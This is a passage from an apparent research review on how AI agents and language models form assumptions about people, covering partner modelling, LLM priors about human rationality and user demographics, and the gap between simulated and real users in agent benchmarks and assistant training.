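Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a single agent trained on a whole pool of partners tends to settle on one fixed, general-purpose policy. They instead grouped the partners, all of which were programs, into clusters and trained a specialist for each, along with networks that infer a partner's intentions and select a specialist. In a hard simulated kitchen, enlarging the pool from 5 partners to 75 helped this system more than it helped a single agent.

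### What a movable belief cannot reach

With a well-chosen α, fixed-share updating has a proven limit on how far its total prediction loss can exceed that of the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight. If that sequence is allowed m − 1 switches over T steps, the limit grows roughly with the square root of T × m. The limit on the average excess per step therefore shrinks as the game goes on, provided the partner does not switch too often.

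The guarantee compares the agent only with clusters on its list. The TALENTS researchers state that, with a truly new strategy, their agent does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy it knows, which may still be very bad. The guarantee also concerns predictions, and the type that best predicts a person's actions may call for the wrong response. A cook who wants tomato soup walks, waits and fetches dishes much like an onion cook, so an onion cluster may predict most of their actions well while the agent ruins every soup. Berk showed that, under Bayes' rule, the posterior would settle on the nearest wrong types. Fixed-share updating lets the agent keep moving among them, but its list contains no better type. The researchers accept that their agent generalises only to people who behave much like the partners in its training data.

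TALENTS calculates how badly each cluster predicted the partner's last action, but uses the results only to compare clusters. It could also check whether the best cluster fits the partner at all, as in the test that Albrecht and colleagues designed. If no cluster fits, it could stop adding ingredients and wait or ask.

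## What language models assume about the people they talk to

Game-playing agents and robots learn about a partner from its moves, but a language model has only text, or sometimes a voice, to go on. It must answer the first message knowing almost nothing about who sent it. The assumptions it starts with come from its training data, which is much larger and less controlled than a pool of simulated partners.

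### Where the prior comes from

A language model first trains by predicting the next word in a vast collection of text by many authors. Knowing what kind of person wrote a passage helps to predict how it continues, so training rewards the model for working this out. Suppose clinicians write 10 per cent of the posts on a health forum, patients write the rest, and a clinician is 20 times as likely to use the word "tachycardia". Once that word appears, the odds that the author is a clinician rise from 1:9 to 20:9, or 69 per cent. The best prediction of what follows is

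P(next word | text) = Σ P(author type | text) × P(next word | text, author type)

summed over all author types. The hidden author plays the same role as the hidden partner in meta-training. Under the conditions that Ortega and colleagues set out, perfect training would give the model a prior that matches the mix of authors in its training text.

Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which shifts the result. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, describe the shift with a formula for the best policy under a common form of this training:

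π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Here π₀(x) is the probability the model originally gave to a response x, r(x) is the reward for that response, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Suppose a model in a dispute gives a conciliatory reply a probability of 70 per cent and a retaliatory one 30 per cent, and r(x)/β is higher by 1 for the conciliatory reply. Training multiplies the odds of the conciliatory reply by about 2.7, which raises its probability to 86 per cent. The reward scores only the model's own answers, but the same weights produce its predictions about people, so the model may come to underestimate how often people retaliate.

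Like a meta-trained agent, a chat model keeps its weights fixed during use and uses the conversation as its memory. It is first trained to predict what authors write, so people who seldom write online are rare in its prior, however often they use the assistant. Nobody can list the types of author in the training text and their shares, as a designer can for a pool of training partners. A language model's estimate of a person may also have little effect on what it does. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which examines models' internal estimates of their opponents' strategies, attributes their difficulty with strategic play to broken links between observations, beliefs and actions.

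Researchers may reach different conclusions about the same model depending on whether they ask it to predict people's behavior, examine its internal state or study its replies.

### How rationally people choose

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of about 13,000 choices between two gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. One choice might be between $4 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of $10. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the second option is worth $5 on average. Someone who is rational in the narrow sense of maximizing expected value always takes it. The researchers gave 9,831 of these problems to models available in 2024 and asked what a participant would choose.

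| Whose choices or predictions | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, answering directly | 0.41 | 0.60 |

The models predicted overly rational choices only when they reasoned step by step. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to the choices people had made.

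Even a perfect guesser can make people look more rational than they are, because the best guess about any individual is whatever most people choose. If 65 per cent of people took the better gamble in every problem, the guesser would name it every time, and people would look fully rational. To avoid this problem, Liu and colleagues also asked the models what proportion of people would choose each option. The correlations with expected value were only slightly lower.

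In a second experiment, the models inferred preferences from choices. They ranked 47 choices among bags of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings and 0.95 with those predicted by a theory in which people mostly choose what they value most. People tend to interpret one another's choices as more rational than they are, so the model shares this human error. For example, both may infer that someone who picked a bad gamble by mistake enjoys risk.

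The gamble test comes close to measuring a prior, because the model knows nothing about the individual participant. But the result depends heavily on the prompt. A model that reasons step by step may solve the problem itself and give its solution as the forecast.

Results for newer models are more mixed. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfect reasoners who expected the same of one another would all pick 0. Of the 28 models, 21 guessed lower against other AI models (median 0) than against people (median 20). A guess of 20 makes sense if people average 30, and people's most common guesses are around 22 to 33, so these models did not treat people as perfect reasoners. Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness, but a model could also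 produce it from published accounts of how people play this well-known game.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, against records of real players. The best models won only 17 per cent of sessions in the same number game, but this is hard to interpret because an average player in a group of ten would win 10 per cent. The models' predictions across nine other tasks are more informative. The leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53 to 70 per cent of the standard deviation in people's answers. Claude Opus 5 came closest to people's average answer but had the narrowest spread of this group. A model can therefore be nearly right about people on average and still underestimate how much they vary. These measures do not show whether the models overestimate people's rationality.

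In the same study, how closely models matched people depended heavily on how they were asked. When Claude Opus 5 repeatedly played the first round of several economic games as a person would, the average distance between its choices and people's was 26.7 points on a 100-point scale. When it described the whole range of people's choices in a single answer, the distance fell to 8.9 points. Most of the general-purpose models also described the variety in people's choices better than they imitated it.

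Shapira and colleagues tested how training on ratings affects a model's ability to predict people. They compared 120 pairs of models, each with a version from before this training and one from after, on 10,050 human decisions in repeated games such as bargaining. The earlier version predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The later version predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once, and in 62 of 90 on gambles. They conclude that training on ratings biases models towards how people ought to behave, which helps when people do behave that way.

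Their round-by-round results also separate the models' prior from how they update it. The later versions won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round of bargaining but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. Further training seems to have improved the models' opening guess about a stranger but made them worse at using what that stranger did next.

A model's own choices are weaker evidence of what it expects from people. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), reasoning models chose between gambles much as an ideal rational agent would. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, lists studies in which models mostly played more fairly, more cooperatively or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people did. But Kim's results show that a model can expect people to play differently than it does.

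### Who the user is

An assistant also forms an impression of the particular person it is talking to. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 constructed conversations to test how stereotypes affect this impression. The simulated user began with a plain greeting or stated their age, gender, race or socio-economic status, then asked for advice in six rounds. The subjects were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup (Asian) and beer (male). The paper tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all small models by 2026 standards.

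At several points, the researchers added the words "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, and recorded the model's internal state. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the users' introductions, then identified a group from that state or output "no information". The researchers also measured which group the model gave the highest probability as the next word, and asked it questions as the user.

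The probe identified the user as Asian in 98.8 per cent of Gemma's conversations after stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero. But when the user asked directly about their own race or another trait, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 per cent of the time. Indirect requests revealed more of the models' assumptions. For example, when a user asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

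For some groups, stereotypes overrode what the user had said. According to the probe, Llama assigned users a gender other than the one they had stated in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations. In Gemma, the stereotyped group ranked above the stated one for users who had introduced themselves as white or non-binary. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the wrong gender more often.

Weak cues can outweigh a clear statement if a model counts each one as separate evidence. Suppose a user mentions six topics, each three times as common among women as among men. If the model treats the topics as independent, they multiply the odds that the user is a woman by 3⁶, or 729. This almost cancels a statement that had raised the odds that the user is a man a thousandfold. But interests cluster, so that someone who likes designing clothes is more likely to enjoy sewing, and the six topics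 together are therefore much weaker evidence than the model assumes.

The experiment shows more about how the model responds to evidence than about its prior. The model's picture of the user changes with the topics. But the probe learned to label a plain greeting "no information", so it cannot show which groups a model treats as more likely before it has any cues. The added sentence may also prompt a guess that the model would not otherwise make. The stories are better evidence that such guesses reach users.

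Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by steering, or adding the probe's weights for a chosen group to their internal states. Steering towards the stated group made that group the most probable in over 77 per cent of conversations, despite the stereotypes. Steering towards "no information" was less successful, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

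Some products also carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT four political opinions through its memory or custom instructions, without naming a party. In new chats, its answers to eight questions on other subjects shifted towards the politics those opinions implied. When an account had no stored opinions, the wording of the answers was closest to that given to the account with Democratic-leaning opinions in its custom instructions. This small study cannot show whether ChatGPT assumes that an unknown user leans left or writes that way for everyone.

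### How old the user is

The same ambiguity affects tests of age. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) put 521 general questions, such as how muscles grow, to eight models that accept speech. Another language model judged whether each answer better suited an adult or a child. When the questions were typed and came with no instructions about style, it judged 51 to 79 per cent of answers better suited to an adult, depending on the model tested.

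This is evidence of a default style, but not necessarily of a belief about the user's age. The study defined the adult style as formal and expert, and the child style as friendly, funny and non-expert, so an adult who wanted a plain, friendly explanation would count as a child. In the neutral conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested, the internal states of Llama and Gemma even shifted towards "child", so a model's style can differ from its internal estimate of the user's age.

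Ambilduke and colleagues also played the questions in synthetic child and adult voices and asked the models to suit their answers to the speaker. On average, the models used the child style in about 70 per cent of answers to children and about 63 per cent of answers to adults. Qwen3-Omni identified 99 per cent of the child voices and 75 per cent of the adult ones, yet it used the adult style in only 26 per cent of its answers to adults. The researchers suggest that training on speech favours a conversational style, whoever is speaking.

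Telling the models the speaker's age raised the share of answers in the right style from about 70 to 95 per cent for children and from about 37 to 62 per cent for adults, but it also strengthened stereotypes. In a separate test, models chose between a stereotyped and an unstereotyped continuation of an older man's words. Qwen3-Omni chose the stereotyped one 53 per cent of the time when it had only his voice and 85 per cent when the prompt said he was elderly, so the near-even split from voice alone did not show that it lacked the stereotype.

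*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) more cleanly separates a model's default assumptions about the user from its response to evidence. It compares answers to child-relevant questions with no cue about age, with a hint in the question, and with an instruction that the user is a child aged 7 to 11. Hints helped some models more than others, and stating the age worked more reliably, but real children may provide only hints.

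A child's voice should be stronger evidence of age, but *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that models neglect it and may give children advice that is safe only for adults. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and Casal (2026) asked three models to estimate the ages of children under 13 from recordings. Every model that answered judged some children aged 5 to 11 to be over 18.

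In one case, a software fault corrupted recordings of children aged 5 to 10, and the model judged the speakers to be in their thirties and forties and invented explanations for its estimates. This accident may come closer to revealing a prior than the deliberate tests do. If the corrupted sound held little usable evidence of age, the estimates must have come mostly from what the model already assumed about speakers.

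## How simulated users differ from real ones

User simulators let developers run thousands of conversations with an assistant without recruiting anyone. A language model plays the user, so its assumptions about people shape how the simulated user behaves. Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulator with people in the same customer-service test and compared the results.

### A simulated customer

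*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests a language model agent on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent can look up and change database records and must follow a written company policy. A second language model plays the customer.

The simulator is a model that receives a private instruction stating who the customer is and what they want. After each message from the agent, it generates the customer's reply from the instruction and the conversation so far. It has no access to the database or the agent's actions there. The program samples each reply from the model's probabilities, so the same instruction can lead to different conversations. The conversation ends when the simulator produces a stop marker, and the program then scores it.

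In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the policy allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent gets full credit if it returns the bottle, makes no other change to the database, and includes the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages, and no credit otherwise.

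This scoring requires each instruction to have exactly one correct outcome. If an instruction did not state a preferred means of payment, for example, the simulator might choose a different one each time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran the tasks repeatedly and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. This builds in the assumption that customers know what they want in every situation that might arise. Across the 165 tasks, what the customer wants also varies much more than how the customer talks, because one model usually plays every customer.

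Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator makes mistakes. In one conversation, it accepted the agent's lamp recommendation without checking that the lamp met its requirements. They suggest that such lapses may be realistic, since real customers vary in skill and knowledge, but this is true only if the simulator's lapses resemble those of real customers.

### Putting people in the simulator's place

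Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific to play the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 simulators, and used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

They combined six comparisons into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

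Index = (style + information + clarification + reaction to errors + ratings + 100 × (1 − calibration error)) / 6

The first four terms compare how often simulators and people do certain things. If a behaviour has frequency M in the simulator and H in people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its turns and people in 15.3 per cent, which gives a score of about 48. The ratings term measures how closely the simulator's survey answers about the agent match people's. The calibration error sorts tasks into bands by difficulty and averages the gap in success rates:

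Calibration error = Σ (share of tasks in the band) × |success with the simulator − success with people|

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another in the same way. DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to people in its reactions to errors (87.6 against 93.5) but not in its style (45.1 against 87.4). More capable models were not reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

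The table compares people with GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's turns that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| contain three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to volunteer more detail. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gave 4.8 identifiers per turn, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered the same question in full sentences, added that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

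In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" and soon had to repeat it. GPT-4o apologised, asked the agent to help find the right booking and moved on to another part of the request. Zhou and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common such exchanges are. The statistics on reactions to errors are approximate, because they are based on counts of certain words and phrases in every turn, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

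### An easier customer

The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by giving information early and cooperating when things go wrong. The agent succeeded less often with the four specialised models than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions.

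The gap persists with newer models. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent of conversations when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. The paper compares this with a 63.6 per cent success rate with people, the same figure that Zhou and colleagues measured with the older GPT-5.2 agent. If the figure comes from that study, the stronger agent may account for part of the wider gap. With simulators trained specifically to play users, the success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with people.

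These rates measure how often the outcome matched the prescribed one, not whether customers were satisfied. People judged the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and considered 33 per cent of the scored successes to be failures or only partly successful. Asking a language model to judge instead does not solve this problem. When GPT-5.1 answered the survey, it rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

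A person may also fail a task by misreading the instructions or choosing something not in them. Some of the gap between 63.6 and 77.8 per cent may therefore come from differences in how well real and simulated users followed their instructions.

### Asking for a more realistic customer

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct these habits by changing the prompt. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. They then ran it on 50 of the tasks.

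| | People | Usual prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns proposing a different approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Calibration error | | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

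The new prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to release information, as intended. But the simulator now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did and showed less emotion than before, despite the instruction to express frustration. The index fell by 6.3 points. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might work. Simulators also do not all err in the same direction. GPT-5-mini proposed a different approach less often than people did, while GPT-4o did so more often.

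### Evidence from other kinds of conversation

The people who played customers in τ-bench were carrying out assigned tasks, with no money of their own at stake. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to check each conversation and kept only those in which the participant had played the part well enough. In a trial on 51 conversations, the check rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. It may have removed some unusual but genuine behaviour, in which case the gap between simulated and real users could be larger than measured.

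Similar differences appear outside customer service. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people and a set of simulated users planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with an assistant. The simulated users were polite in 99.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 4.7 per cent for the people. They also wrote 178 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn, while people wrote 37. Simulated users nearly always praised the assistant's answers and promised to follow its advice, whereas most people gave no feedback. The two groups did not always talk to the same assistants, which may explain some of the difference.

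In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead of role-playing. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a collection of exchanges between people and a chatbot, and gave each person's goal to 24 simulators. A language model described the user's behavior in each conversation, and the researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how real and simulated users were spread across the clusters.

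Two sets of real users with similar goals diverged by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator diverged from real users by 0.246 on coding. On writing, the closest diverged by 0.411, even though it had been trained on WildChat itself. Most of the simulators behaved much like one another, so adding another model to a pool may add little variety. However, combining two simulators that behaved differently produced a mixture closer to real users than either was alone.

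A simulator's rank can depend on the test. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to simulate people, was nearly the best of the 24 simulators on coding conversations, but it had the lowest User-Sim Index of the 31 models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a separate team, cast doubt on the index in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They deliberately spoiled a simulator in ten ways, such as making it approve broken work or state all its requirements at the start. The behavioural part of the index did not reliably fall in any case, while three other sets of measures each caught five or six. The users in this test were building web apps, games and similar products, so the index may work better in customer service. The unspoiled conversations also came from a simulator, and a fault can make a simulator more like people in some respects. Ending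 conversations early, for instance, made their length more realistic. Even so, a lead of a few points on the index is weak evidence that one simulator is better than another. The differences in particular behaviours, such as the share of very short turns, do not depend on how the index combines them.

### Which people the simulators represent worst

An average over all participants can hide large differences between groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared speakers of Standard American English with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. The researchers recruited three age groups in the United States, along with people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 members, but the group of AAVE speakers over 55 had only 22.

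Each person played the customer in four of 18 shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, the researchers had GPT-4o play both customer and agent five times in every shop task. They picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent), so the average success rate with the simulator was 50 per cent. The table gives the success rates with people and the calibration error, measured here in percentage points over the six levels.

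| Group | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18 to 34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 35 to 54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 18 to 34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 35 to 54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
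| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

After the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for AAVE speakers (p < 0.001). Among people over 55, they were about 3.5 times as high (p = 0.001), but the size of that gap is uncertain because there were few older AAVE speakers. Success did not differ significantly between countries (all p > 0.49).

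A good match on average can hide errors that cancel out. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent's overall success rate was almost exactly the 50 per cent it achieved with the simulator, yet the calibration error was 11.7 points. Among all the US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8 per cent of conversations on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and in 39.0 per cent on tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time.

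Some of this error comes from the method. Five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty well. An agent that succeeds at a task 30 per cent of the time still has a 17 per cent chance of failing all five runs, in which case the task is counted as impossible. Small groups add more noise. A group of 40 people has only about 27 conversations at each level, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 5 points. These problems affect every group, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the dialects.

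Further changes to the simulator's prompt reduced calibration error for some groups but raised it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use polite expressions sparingly, the error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. In a second attempt, they gave the simulator a typical name and home city from each country, and the error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria.

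### Misrepresented or badly served

The table supports two separate claims about AAVE speakers. The calibration error measures how badly the simulator predicts the agent's results with a group, and the success rate measures how well the agent does with that group. If an agent succeeded with a group 30 per cent of the time on every task, and the simulator predicted 30 per cent, the calibration error would be zero even though the agent served the group badly. The error would be large if the simulator predicted 50 per cent for a group with which the agent succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

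Success rate and calibration error overlap in this study because Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulator. A group's calibration error cannot be much smaller than the gap between its average success rate and the simulator's 50 per cent. That gap is 10.6 points for AAVE speakers and 0.6 for speakers of Standard American English. Much of the difference in calibration between the dialects may therefore reflect the difference in success, so it is only weak evidence that the simulator imitates one group's way of talking better than the other's.

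Turn length and politeness do not explain the gap in success either. AAVE speakers used about as many words per turn as speakers of Standard American English (12.4 and 12.6) and were polite about equally often. However, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, for AAVE speakers (39.0 per cent of tasks) than for the other group (25.2 per cent). All the AAVE speakers in the comparison were Black and all the speakers of Standard American English were White, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

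Users' own mistakes can also lower an agent's success rate. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They traced 62.2 per cent of the human failures to the user alone and 24.5 per cent to the agent alone. With the simulator, they traced 40.0 per cent to the user alone and 48.9 per cent to the agent alone. Developers who studied only simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's execution and might overlook how it handles people who misunderstand or leave something out. The researchers do not break these causes down by dialect.

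Neither study shows that simulators caused agents to serve any group worse. The researchers tested finished models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, and neither team trained its agent with the simulators it was comparing. The agent's difficulty with AAVE speakers could come from its general training text, from how participants carried out the tasks, or from something else. To establish a causal link, researchers would have to train copies of one agent with different simulators and then test each copy with people.

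## What assistants learn from simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different user simulators and then had people compare the trained assistants. The starting model, training method and reward were the same, so the copies differed only in the simulated users they were trained with.

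### The user as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next situation after an action. In a conversation, the situation is everything said so far and the assistant's action is its reply. What happens next depends on the user:

P(next situation | conversation so far, reply) = P(user's next message | conversation so far, reply)

A simulator stands in for the user during training, much as a training partner stands in for a human player in Overcooked. Suh and colleagues argue that language models playing users are so predictable that the assistant practises in only a narrow range of conversations.

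Each simulated user had a goal that a language model had summarised from a real WildChat conversation. The simulator received the goal, but the assistant had to work it out from the messages. Conversations lasted at most five exchanges. The researchers compared four simulators, all built from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

| Simulator | Opening message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | Written by a model told to act as a user | Written by the same model |
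| Role-player with real openings | Taken from WildChat | Written by a model told to act as a user |
| Role-player with personas | Taken from WildChat | Written by a model told to be typical, impatient, easily sidetracked or a careless typist |
| Fitted simulator | Taken from WildChat | Written by a model trained on real users' messages |

The fitted simulator uses behaviour cloning to predict messages instead of moves. It learned to predict the user's side of about 269,000 conversations. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' clones, it uses the whole conversation so far, so it can keep a user's manner consistent across messages.

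Two language models scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant had met the user's goal, and the reward was the average of the two scores. The assistant held five conversations for each goal, and training made its replies more likely if they came from conversations that scored above the average of the five. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations. The main assistant was a small model with 3 billion parameters.

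### Results with people

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better one. The conversation then continued from that reply for at least five turns. The table counts ties as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the assistant named first | 95% confidence interval |
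|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against trained with the plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training with the plain role-player raised the judges' score for the assistant from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator, but people noticed no overall improvement.

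The two simulators in this study differed in both their opening and later messages, so the human results cannot show which difference mattered more. A test on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat, helps separate the two effects. The assistant writes only the last reply in each conversation, and three language models not used in training check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

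| Training partner | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fitted simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real openings account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the plain role-player and the fitted simulator, and more realistic later messages account for the other 4.9. Adding personas brought a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. The persona-trained assistant lost to the one trained with the fitted simulator in 58.5 per cent of comparisons, but no people tested the persona-trained assistant.

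The fitted simulator's advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role play (11.8) and editing (10.2). It had no clear advantage in mathematics or coding, where a reply is more often simply right or wrong. The four simulators ranked in the same order when used to train a smaller assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues trained each assistant only once with each simulator, so this repeated result makes the ranking less likely to be due to chance.

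Replacing the model behind the personas with two newer, stronger ones did not significantly change the share of requirements that the assistants met, which went from 57.7 per cent to 57.5 and 59.2. Fitted simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 per cent, and only the largest was clearly better than the others. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a typical user, whereas a larger fitted model captures more of what real users do.

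### Transfer between simulators

The researchers also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One of these was a second fitted simulator, trained on WildChat conversations from another period, most of them with other assistants. The scores below are out of 100 and are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to please.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with fitted simulator |
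|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fitted simulator did as well with the plain role-player as the assistant trained with the role-player. When both were tested with the fitted simulator, the assistant trained with the role-player scored 9.6 points lower. A likely reason is that real users' messages include much of what a role-player would write, since some users are polite and well organised, but a role-player rarely writes like other users.

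Testing with several simulators could therefore reveal a narrow assistant before anyone recruits participants. In this study, this testing ranked the two trained assistants in the same order as people did, but two assistants are too few to show that it would do so generally. The judges in this test had also supplied the training reward.

### What the fitted simulator leaves out

A simulator fitted to real conversations reflects the selection of people in them. The version of WildChat that Suh and colleagues used already excluded conversations that automatic filters had flagged as toxic, so abusive users are rare or absent. The researchers then kept only conversations in English, which removed over 40 per cent of the rest. They also removed any conversation whose opening contained a seven-word phrase found more than 100 times in the collection. This was meant to exclude prompts that people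 copy and paste, but it also removed conversations from real users who rely on such prompts.

The simulator's sampling settings narrow the range further. At each step, a "temperature" of 0.7 makes likely words even more likely, and a cut-off then keeps only the most likely words that together make up 90 per cent of the probability. Suppose 90 per cent of users would begin their reply with "Thanks" and 10 per cent with "No". The temperature changes these figures to about 96 and 4 per cent, and the cut-off then removes "No", so a reaction that the simulator had learned correctly would never appear in training. All four simulators used these settings, so they do not bias the comparison, but they do reduce the range of reactions included in the resulting prior.

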